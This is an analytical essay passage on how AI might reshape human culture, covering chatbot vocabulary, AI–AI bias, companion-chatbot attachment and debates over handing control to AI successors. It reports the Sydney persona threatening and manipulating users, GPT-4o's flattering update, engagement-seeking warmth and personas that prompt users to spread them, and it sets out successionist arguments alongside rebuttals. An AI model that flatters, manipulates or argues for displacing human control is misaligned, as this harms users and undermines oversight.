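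Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent. When they had to choose between the two, they chose the chatbot's word 63 per cent of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed a pattern in its vocabulary. People copy human conversation partners to a similar extent, but hundreds of millions of people now talk to the same few chatbots.

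This is good evidence of changed behaviour, and the forced choice hints at a mild change in preference. But growth incentives explain very little of it. OpenAI gained nothing when podcast hosts said "delve", and the hosts didn't get ahead of their rivals by saying it. The word spread as a side effect of a product's popularity. It also went away within about two years, once people noticed it and some began to find it embarrassing. But people can give up a word with almost no effort, and a school that has let its tutors go cannot reverse course so easily.

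### Better work that is more alike

AI can improve each piece of work while making the whole collection more uniform. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from an AI system first. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative and better written, especially when the writer was not very creative. But those stories were also more similar to one another than the unaided stories were.

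This finding comes closest, among those on what people write, to the mechanism the argument describes. Every writer does better by taking the AI's idea, even if everyone would prefer a more varied anthology. The simulations by Zhong and colleagues show how such a trade-off could slow the improvement of a skill. But the experiment itself didn't include competition, and it measured what people produced, not what they had come to admire.

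The effect on a whole culture also depends on what AI writing replaces. Variety is most at risk where people who already had something to say start from an AI's suggestion. But if the Louisville dog-walker would otherwise have had no website, a bland one adds a little variety. Yakura and colleagues note that language models help non-native speakers write formal English, which should let readers hear from some people they otherwise would not have. And AlphaGo, as already described, led Go players to try new moves of their own.

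### AI systems that prefer AI writing

AI systems also make choices on people's behalf, such as which product to recommend or which job application to put first. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of descriptions of consumer products, academic papers or films, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item to pick. The models consistently tended to choose the items that a language model had described.

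The models may have preferred the machine descriptions because they were better. Laurito and colleagues checked this by asking people to make the same choices, and they had a weaker preference for the machine versions or none at all. Quality is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the group was small. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

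This bias would create a growth incentive even if no human shared it. For example, a potter might sell bowls through an online marketplace where a third of her customers now let an AI assistant choose for them. If the assistants passed over her own descriptions in favour of machine-written ones, she might have a chatbot rewrite hers, even if she and her remaining customers thought the new text was worse. In the earlier model, the assistants would have raised s, the advantage of machine writing, without changing anyone's opinion of it. The experiment demonstrates the bias, but the rest of the example needs evidence that sellers have noticed the bias and changed how they write.

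### AI output that returns as training data

Companies train language models on text from the web, including Common Crawl's archive. People then publish what the models write, and some of that text ends up in the next archive, which companies use to train later models. Researchers worry that this will make the models' writing less and less varied, a process they call model collapse. Fresh human writing and speech should limit this, but Yakura and colleagues warn that they may help less than expected because people have begun to talk like the models.

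An example with invented numbers shows when the loop would matter. Suppose people use a certain phrase in 1 per cent of texts, and every new model uses it three times as often as it appeared in the training data. Suppose also that AI writes 24 per cent of each new batch of text. The phrase then appears in 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 3, or about 1.5 per cent, of the next batch, and after many rounds it levels off at about 2.7 per cent. If each model instead uses the phrase five times as often as its training data, it keeps spreading until it appears in a large share of what the models write. This happens whenever AI's share of the text, multiplied by how many times more often models use the phrase than their training data, is 1 or more. If AI writes 24 per cent of the text, models would have to use the phrase about 4.2 times as often, but if AI wrote half of all text, twice as often would be enough.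 These numbers assume that nobody filters the data or corrects the models, but companies do both.

Sahoo's main example is "Sydney", a persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. In long conversations it declared its love for users, threatened them and tried to manipulate them. Microsoft had not programmed this behaviour, and many users tried to provoke it because it was so strange. News reports and social media posts about Sydney then became potential training data, and Sahoo says users could easily get models from other companies to behave the same way.

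The last step is the weakest. Sahoo's source for it is a blog post from 2023, which is early for evidence about models trained on the coverage of Sydney. A model that can play Sydney on request has learned about the character, as it has learned about Hamlet, but the loop has changed AI behaviour only if later models take on the role without being asked.

Text can also return to an AI system's answers without any training, when the system searches the web. In May 2024 Google's AI search summaries included advice to mix glue into pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. Journalists wrote about the mistake, and one of them baked and ate such a pizza. In June, when someone asked how much glue to add, the summary gave an amount and cited her article about the mistake as a source.

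The advice to put glue on pizza changed the supply of bad advice, but it did not change what people wanted. Growth incentives may have contributed, if competition led Google to release the summaries before they were ready. Those incentives also gave Google a reason to fix the problem, because ridicule was bad for its business. Companies have much less reason to correct a turn of phrase or a slight bias in favour of machine writing, since few users would notice and fewer would complain.

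## Measuring attachment to AI systems and public attitudes toward them

Many people protested in August 2025 when OpenAI withdrew a chatbot they had grown fond of. Such attachment is closer to what the argument about growth incentives predicts than any count of web pages or songs. It matters how common this attachment is and whether it makes people think better of AI in general.

### Company, advice and romance

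Before a trial described below, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports that a third said they had. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Only 5 per cent had used a product made for companionship, and most used general assistants such as ChatGPT. The question is broad, since someone who once asked a chatbot for comfort after a bad day and someone who says good night to one would both answer yes.

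Younger people report more use. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70 per cent of American teenagers use AI companions, though this includes teenagers who have tried one but don't use it regularly. Romantic use is less common. *Counterfeit Connections* (2025), a report from Brigham Young University, found that 19 per cent of US adults had ever chatted with an AI system designed to act as a romantic partner. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that up to a fifth of chatbot users regularly ask for advice on personal matters.

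Emotional use of AI looks much smaller in records of conversations. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of messages. The share can be this low even if many people have confided in a chatbot, because most of them turn to it for company only occasionally and also ask it about things like recipes and spreadsheets.

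### What companies are rewarded for

A company that sells an AI companion by subscription earns more the longer its customers stay, whether or not their lives improve. Suppose two apps each cost £10 a month. One suggests that a lonely user ring his sister, and loses 5 per cent of its subscribers each month, while the other keeps him talking by asking another question, and loses 3 per cent. The average customer pays the first company £200 in total and the second £333, so the second can spend more on finding new customers.

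Models can also become flattering and warm without anyone trying to keep users hooked. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and raters usually judge a single short exchange. Kirk and colleagues found that a warm manner appeals most in early exchanges like these. In their trial, people at first rated versions of a model that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than versions that avoided one. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, and at no stage did people find the warm versions more helpful.

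They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, using another AI model to score them, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. They suggest that training on short-term ratings may be the reason, but did not test this.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o praise users' ideas no matter how bad they were. OpenAI explained the next month that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay written with AI assistance, also claims that users who tested the update came back more often and that OpenAI then released it despite an internal warning, but this claim needs a better source.

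OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, after widespread mockery. It had commercial reasons both to please users and to stop when the flattery became embarrassing. A slightly warmer manner, which most users enjoy, would not provoke the same reaction.

### Loneliness and what the chatbot replaces

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

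In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that the voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness compared with the text chatbots, but that this advantage faded with heavy use. In the abstract of a revised version, they report no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. The apparent benefit of voice should therefore carry little weight.

The remaining finding is that people who chose to spend longer with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for how they started. This is a correlation, so longer use may not be the cause. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one makes people more or less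 lonely.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long study with a control group, found the opposite correlation. Loneliness fell further among participants who sent the chatbot more messages, though they too chose how much to write.

Studies that compare a chatbot with a specified alternative are more informative. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study it covers, texting a randomly assigned person every day helped more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly first. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial in which loneliness fell faster among students assigned a well-being app than among those without it.

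These results are compatible because talking to a chatbot can be better than spending an evening alone and worse than spending it with a friend, so the effect depends on which it replaces.

In May and June 2026, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly to get things done, and randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. They spent no more or less time working. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking the chatbot.

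If this is right, AI can displace human company even for people who never wanted company from it. But the effect is small. If the two groups had started out alike, a randomly chosen person from the fourteen-day group would have been less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53 times in 100. In their written answers, 42 per cent of the fourteen-day group reported little or no change in their social lives.

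The design had weaknesses too. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who had promised to give up AI for a fortnight may have decided to see more of their friends. In the fourteen-day group, 86 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent in the other group. The researchers recruited only people who would accept $40 a week to stop using AI, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

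Two weeks after the trial, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely and reported using AI less. But usage records from the participants who shared them showed no clear difference between the groups, so people may have returned to their old habit more fully than they realised.

### Wanting more while enjoying it less

The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing whether an AI system can change what people want from AI. The researchers altered an open model, Llama 3.1, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Each participant talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or politics.

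The table compares people who had one of the warm versions with people who had one of the cold ones.

| Measure, on a scale of 100 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Saw the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Felt that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Felt understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanted AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believed that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

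People became most attached to moderately warm versions, and the warmest put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version people became most attached to.

Over the month, people came to find the warm versions less engaging and felt less understood by them, but became sadder at parting from them, especially in the last week. Warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. Twenty-three per cent of all participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. Some people would show this pattern by chance whichever version they had, so the difference between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

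This is a problem for Davidson's expectation that people will pay for the AI systems that serve them best, because at least some people came to want more of something they enjoyed less and that did not help them. It also supports Kulveit's reply that what people want depends partly on the culture around them, since the researchers had changed only how the model talked.

The change in beliefs matters more for the claim about culture. Believing that AI is conscious is a step towards believing that AI systems are owed something, and four weeks of small talk moved that belief by five points, while a single conversation did not. But the trial compared warm AI with cold AI rather than with no AI, and most participants still believed that AI is not conscious. The trial also can't show whether the new beliefs lasted or would affect how anyone votes or spends money.

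People can also rely on AI without feeling attached to it. Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Two or three weeks later, 75 per cent of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships reported having followed its advice, as did 60 per cent of the control group, who had only chatted about hobbies. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62 per cent reported following the advice. The well-being of those who had discussed personal matters was ultimately no better than that of the control group. The study did not include human advisers, so it doesn't show that people prefer advice from AI.

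### The campaign to save GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated it several times over the following year to make it more personable. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and some described the loss as the death of a friend or lover. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, explaining that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day.

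The protest did change OpenAI's decision for about six months, but that does not by itself show that users had become loyal to an AI system at the expense of other people. The concession cost OpenAI little, because it already had the model and the people who wanted it were paying. Companies have also given in to customers over much smaller matters. Coca-Cola replaced its recipe in 1985 and brought the old one back within three months after furious complaints.

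Grieving for a chatbot is still different from missing a flavour. Some users plainly felt they had lost a companion, while others may have wanted a familiar work tool back. Nobody has published a reliable count of either group. The 0.1 per cent figure understates loyalty among users who could still choose the model, because it includes non-paying users, who could not. It still amounts to several hundred thousand people out of several hundred million.

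They were loyal to one model. Many disliked its successor and blamed the company that made both. Attachment like this can slow a company down without making anyone keener on AI in general. In this case, it was too weak to prevent the model's final retirement.

### Personas that ask users to spread them

GPT-4o also features in most of the cases that Adele Lopez describes in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez searched Reddit and other sites for people who believed they had "awakened" a personality in a chatbot. She reports that these users began publishing long texts that the chatbot had written about its own consciousness around April 2025. These texts repeatedly mentioned spirals, recursion and flames. Many users shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots, or "spores", which are files meant to preserve a particular persona. Some campaigned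 for AI rights.

Lopez made these observations carefully, but she was one person working independently. She had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and some tens of thousands. With an estimated 800 million ChatGPT users, 20,000 cases would amount to one user in 40,000. She looked for striking public examples and saw few complete conversations, so her collection can't show how often personas ask users to spread them, or how often users suggest it first.

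She calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, which she thinks it usually does. Readers challenged this because she had not measured harm. One pointed out that people who believe a chatbot is conscious may think they are giving it humanitarian aid, and that such people would be mistaken but hardly infected. Another compared the seeds to chain letters, which spread because they contain instructions to copy them, even though paper has no desires.

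The comparison with chain letters explains a good deal about which texts people find online. If a thousand users get mystical texts from a chatbot and a few of those texts include a request to be posted online, the texts that other people later find will mostly be ones with that request. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, examines what the comparison with parasites would predict, which is more useful than arguing over whether "parasite" is the right word. For example, if successful seeds were evolving, later ones should call up personas more reliably than early ones when researchers try them on the same model.

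The cases illustrate Kulveit's fear that ideas could persuade people to work to spread them through AI systems. They also show how much such ideas still depend on people, who had to copy the prompts, open the accounts and pay for the subscriptions. Lopez noticed that the activity slowed in August 2025, at about the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. It had not stopped, and about half of the seeds she tried still worked to some extent on GPT-5.

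### What the wider public thinks

People attached to a chatbot are a minority, and polls of the wider public show more concern about AI than excitement. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Half also expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 5 per cent expected an improvement.

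Use of AI rose over much of the same period. Pew found that the share of US adults who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled between the summer of 2023 and early 2025, to 34 per cent. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that 66 per cent used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen and worry had grown.

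The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, asks about AI consciousness and rights in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, about one in five US adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to feel. Seventy-one per cent agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for it. Yet 69 per cent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, and 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than people.

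Many people must have agreed both that sentient AI would deserve respect and that nobody should build it. These views are compatible, just as someone can want both strict animal welfare laws and fewer farms. Growing moral concern for AI is therefore poor evidence that people want AI to have a larger role. The questions were about hypothetical machines, and people may answer differently about an assistant they use every day. The survey is also three years old, and chatbots have improved a great deal since.

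### How use can rise while approval falls

The simplest explanation is that use and disapproval of AI are rising among different people. Suppose 20 of 100 adults use AI, and a few years later 40 do. If all the users approve of AI throughout, while the number of non-users who disapprove rises from 30 to 50, use and disapproval both grow by 20 percentage points.

Alternatively, the same person may use AI and resent it, like the tenant who hated using an AI system to answer letting agents. She could value the tool for finding her a flat and still resent what AI had done to renting. An employee whose manager makes him use AI has even less reason to like it.

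Surveys of the same people before and after they began to use AI could distinguish between these explanations, but national polls taken years apart cannot. If approval rose among new users while it fell in the country as a whole, the change the argument predicts would be happening without showing up in the national polls.

The polls so far are evidence against the strongest version of the claim. In Davidson's scenario, people adopt beliefs that justify what they do, but the public as a whole became more worried about AI in the first years of mass use. However, three years is a short time for beliefs to change in response to behaviour, and young people, who use AI most, have had little time to influence the average. The polls are still consistent with the weaker version, in which people depend on AI without approving of it.

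In the model of parents and tutors, conformity favours the majority view, so if most people are worried about AI, admiration of it is less likely to become the norm. But this works only where people can tell what others think. If everyone at an office uses AI and nobody mentions their doubts, a new employee will probably conclude that her colleagues are happy with it.

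## Deciding whether a shift toward AI is a loss or an improvement

Most people in those polls are worried about AI. If most people in fifty years admire AI systems and want them to run more of the world, that change would not be a loss just because people today would dislike it. A devout merchant in 1400 might have been horrified to learn that people now lend money at interest, marry outside their faith and elect women, but hardly anyone thinks his horror counts against those changes.

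Later approval is no better as a standard. Past changes look like progress partly because they produced the values by which people now judge them. A generation that had given its land to machines could likewise approve of having done so. Duvenaud warned Wiblin that people picture moral progress as more of what they already value, but he expects unguided moral change to lead to an outcome that people today would find alien and wrong.

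### Keeping the decision in human hands

Duvenaud and Kulveit therefore care more about who makes the decision than about its outcome. Duvenaud told Wiblin that many people would ask why anyone should insist on human wishes when more deserving beings may come along. He answered that people in some sense decide what counts as deserving, and that it would be surprising if the best possible world for such beings required everyone alive to die or suffer. People might even give AI systems most of the universe and keep Earth as a nature reserve. He wants any such future to be chosen by people, because competition could otherwise lead to one that nobody endorses.

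This position has the advantage that nobody has to decide now whether AI systems are conscious. If people are still in control in 2100 and conclude that AI systems deserve the future, they can hand it over then. Kulveit adds that people could first become much wiser, individually and collectively. He accuses supporters of replacement of arguing that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had defended the much bolder claim that whatever succession happens by default will be good.

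But waiting could do harm if AI systems can suffer, since each year of human control might be another year of mistreatment. People can't decide whether a machine feels pain the way they can decide who gets land or money. Kulveit also argues that human extinction would betray earlier generations and go against what they wanted. That argument is risky because those generations include the merchant of 1400, who might also have opposed changes we now see as improvements.

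People can keep the ability to decide without making every decision themselves. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He thinks handing them over might increase people's effective control. A town that lets an AI system run its flood defences gives up many small decisions but gains more control over whether it floods, provided the town can take the job back.

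### Barnett and the aristocrats

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, agrees that people will probably lose most of their influence but doesn't think this has to be bad. He compares humanity to the eighteenth-century aristocracy, which might have kept its relative power for a few more decades by delaying the industrial revolution. Instead, many aristocrats gained from the new industries, some became industrialists, and most other people ended up better off. Barnett argues that AI systems may have interests too, and that an impartial observer would not ignore a mind because it ran on silicon. He expects people to live off their property, as many pensioners do, and the law to protect them from AI systems that are collectively far stronger, much as it now protects each person from everyone else.

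In an April 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett described one kind of disempowerment in which people receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but have a high standard of living. He called this acceptable and more or less the default, and thought a much worse kind was less likely. He complained that the paper shows only that some outcome in this broad range could happen, then implies that it would be bad. Kulveit makes the reverse complaint about supporters of replacement.

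Duvenaud uses the aristocracy as a warning. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see the new industries growing, yet they missed most of the new wealth and, as far as he understands, ended up slightly poorer. Even if Barnett is right about the aristocrats, the people who gained from their decline were human beings, who could be hungry or happy. Nobody knows whether AI systems can benefit in that way. If they can't, the comparison loses most of its moral force, because people would be giving up influence to machines that couldn't benefit from it.

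A small share of a much larger economy could also leave people with more of some goods and less of others. Duvenaud imagines a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times as large as the present one. If people received 0.5 per cent of an economy 1,000 times as large, they would have about five times their present income and could buy far more of anything machines can make more of. But machines can't make much more land. If people and AI systems all spent the same fraction of their income on land, people could afford only 0.5 per cent of it. They could keep more by refusing to sell what they already owned, but only as long as the law and public opinion allowed it.

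### Hanson's cure for human culture

Barnett and Duvenaud both judge the future against a present they find tolerable. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a response to Sahoo, questions whether civilisation is organised around human flourishing even now. Robin Hanson goes further, arguing that human culture is already going wrong and that AI could fix it.

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson blames weak selection and shrinking variety for cultures going off course. He compares a culture to a car on a winding road, which stays on the road only if its steering responds quickly enough for the speed and the bends. He thinks technology and business still adapt well, because a firm can try a new method, and fail, on its own. Shared norms can't be tested that way, and people admire activists who change them for reasons that have little to do with whether a society will last.

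He projects that the world's population and economy will peak and decline, that innovation will slow to a halt, and that small, insular religious groups with large families will eventually take over. A group of 300,000 people that doubled every twenty years would number nearly 10 billion after three centuries, but it would have to maintain its birth rate and retain its members throughout.

Hanson admits that the obvious remedies are terrible, since dividing the world into isolated cultures would hold back innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease would do severe harm. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he proposes letting markets select among AI systems, because people who resist more capitalism in their own lives seem to mind it less for machines. He explains in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that companies could copy digital minds faster than the economy could grow, which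 would push the minds' wages down to subsistence. Digital minds could then succumb to poverty as easily as people did several centuries ago, so selection among their cultures would be strong again.

People could prevent this by loving AI systems too much and protecting them from the market, or by fearing them too much and forcing them to follow human culture. In the second case, Hanson expects AI systems to drift along with that culture, so he counts continued drift as a neglected downside of work on AI safety.

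Hanson recommends much the same process that Duvenaud fears. A reader of Hanson's proposal objected that the obvious way for an AI culture to adapt would be to cut people out altogether. The reader also noticed that Hanson uses "adaptive" in several senses. An AI system that earned its owner a fortune would be adaptive in the market sense, even if human birth rates kept falling.

Hanson cares about adaptation because a lineage that dies out can't achieve anything else. That is true, but a lineage can also survive by dropping everything its founders cared about. He could reply that human cultures do this even without AI. He thinks people should accept about as much change in the values of digital minds as there would have been in the values of human descendants if digital minds had never existed. This reply works only for people who are willing to regard digital minds as their heirs.

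### The case for a successor

AI successionists are willing to do so. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella organises symposia on the "worthy successor", which he defines as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. The Center for Genetics and Society republished a report on one of these symposia.

The journalist Sigal Samuel attended another of these symposia in New York in September 2025 and described it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026). Faggella told the audience that the capacity for experience may be the most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and experience kinds of bliss that people can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it? A researcher from a major AI company later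 told Samuel that he would be fine with humans dying out, because AI systems trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. Others at the event hoped to enhance people or merge them with machines.

Faggella has a point that if experience is what matters, it would be odd for it to matter in only one species. But his argument depends on AI systems having experiences. If they don't, replacing humanity with them would leave nobody to have experiences or to notice the mistake.

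Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. This gives people a reason to refuse to justify their existence on a cosmic scale. It gives weaker support to the claim that an AI successor's life would be worth less than theirs, because a conscious AI system would also be someone. Samuel concedes that humans have always changed, and that traditional humanism has no good answer about which further changes to accept.

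*Why I am not a successionist* contrasts the evolution of chimpanzees into humans with an imaginary case in which chimpanzees farm llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Both stories end with a more capable species in charge, but in the second the chimpanzees have no descendants. The contrast will persuade people who care about their line of descent, but probably not anyone who shares Faggella's view.

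### Why successionist ideas appeal to people

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Kulveit explains the appeal of successionism through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. For example, an engineer may want to think of herself as a good person while spending her days making AI more capable, even though she knows the arguments that advanced AI could kill everyone. She grew up believing that technology makes life better, but she may also dread extinction, grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete and fear ending up on the wrong side of history. Any story that relieves these tensions can spread, whether or not it is true. Successionism relieves all of them by making her a hero who is helping to bring about something good and inevitable.

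Most of the story draws on older ideas. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children", and campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals made it easier to present loyalty to humans as a prejudice. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton as saying that succession to AI is inevitable and people should not resist it. Kulveit thinks AI systems may spread milder versions of these ideas, since a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious can win sympathy. But companies have reasons to train their models to seem harmless and deny being conscious.

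Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true, although he believes it is false and dangerous. Explaining why people hold a belief does not refute it. Someone may believe that exercise is healthy because the thought makes her feel virtuous, but exercise is still healthy. Explaining successionism's appeal does weaken any argument from its popularity. If engineers would come to like successionism even if it were false, their liking it is little evidence that it is true. The explanation does not answer Faggella's argument about experience, and Kulveit puts his answers in a separate appendix.

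If comfort and catchiness count against successionism, they also count against the belief that people should stay in control. That belief comforts people who fear becoming obsolete, lets them see themselves as defenders of humanity and flatters their species. A reader of Kulveit's essay turned his arguments into slogans such as "Humans really do matter", then felt bad about having produced material for a war of slogans.

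Kulveit's explanation could also be wrong about who becomes a successionist. He expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development, so engineers should become more sympathetic to replacement after they join an AI company. If they already held that view when they applied, the companies may attract such people. Kulveit also acknowledges that successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. Many engineers tell themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better if responsible people build the technology. His account doesn't explain why anyone would adopt successionism instead of these easier excuses. Samuel's article can't settle this either, because the guests she met came by invitation.

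### The dispute over a handover in 2026

Samuel considers successionism highly influential, but the leaders of AI companies distanced themselves from anything like it in the autumn of 2026. In a lecture at Harvard that October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will run companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people accept this future because it seems inevitable, even if they don't think it's good.

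Ball developed the point in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which gives his own views and not necessarily the company's. He imagines a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest better than people can. Competition then pushes the firm's managers and owners to give up control, and the market may end up serving machines at least as much as people. Ball allows that people might benefit tremendously if the machines valued people highly.

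At Harvard he argued for "human chauvinism" because people built civilisation and should go on directing it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agreed with his conclusion but complained that he had said too little about what makes human leadership worth defending. The complaint has some force, since building something doesn't usually give people the right to keep running it if they run it badly.

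On 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that some employees at the AI company Anthropic expect people to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases people should. She also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.

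In NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, because legitimacy and self-determination matter more than efficiency. He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. He has mixed views on AI doing those tasks, and noted that people may want to keep some activities for themselves even where AI is better at them. He accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same automation.

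Amodei's distinction is clear for a self-driving car, but much less so for Ball's imaginary firm, whose owners keep all their legal rights but no longer make any decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that AI companies have no workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent systems. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build them. He quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that for decades the organisations that took advanced AI most seriously have been the most successful.

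Public statements are weak evidence of what AI companies will do. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing over decisions is feeding a backlash, which gives them a commercial reason to praise human control. Positions also change. In May 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company wanted to build tools and "not entities to replace [people]". The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts this with a 2017 blog post in which he wrote that humanity could either merge with digital intelligence or fade into an evolutionary side branch.

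### Three tests and an acre of land

None of these arguments settles whether a particular change would be a loss, but three tests can help. They can be applied to Duvenaud's example of the family on an acre of land. He expects a long, comfortable period first, in which services become cheap and few people mind that the machine economy keeps growing. The conflict begins once that economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. By then, many people think it selfish, or even "speciesist", for one household to keep an acre that could support millions of digital minds. Suppose a government that shares this norm taxes land so heavily that most households have to give up their gardens and move into flats.

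The endorsement test is whether people would approve of the change if they knew how it had come about. The growth test is whether the norm would have spread if it had not helped anyone expand. The objection test is whether the people who lose by the change can object with some chance of success. The answers depend on details that Duvenaud leaves open, so here are three invented versions of the story.

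In the first case, companies that want the land pay for a campaign against gardens. A public inquiry exposes the campaign but also finds strong evidence that the digital minds are conscious and happy. Most households still approve, and the rest can get the tax overturned if they persuade enough others.

In the second case, people adopt the norm out of sympathy for digital minds, even in regions where nobody wants the land. They know exactly how they came to hold it and are proud of it. The majority then taxes the minority out of their homes and abolishes their right to appeal.

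In the third, AI assistants quietly promote the norm because their makers profit from it. People would be furious if they found out. They still have votes and working courts, but they don't use them against the change because they think it is fair.

| Version | Endorsement test | Growth test | Objection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open campaign | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Sincere majority | Pass | Pass | Fail |
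| Hidden promotion | Fail | Fail | Pass, on paper |

The growth test alone can't show that a change is bad. Duvenaud himself thinks that democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies. If he is right, democracy fails the growth test too. Hanson would reject the test because he counts a growth advantage in a norm's favour. If a norm fails the test, that is better treated as a reason to look harder at who promoted it and what they gained.

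The endorsement test comes closer to what people usually mean by a loss, but the answer depends on whom researchers ask. People may approve of the land norm because they grew up with it, while their grandparents may reject it because they grew up with gardens. Researchers could bring both generations together, tell them how the norm spread and let them question advocates from each side who had nothing to gain. If the two groups moved towards the same answer, that would be better evidence than either group's first opinion.

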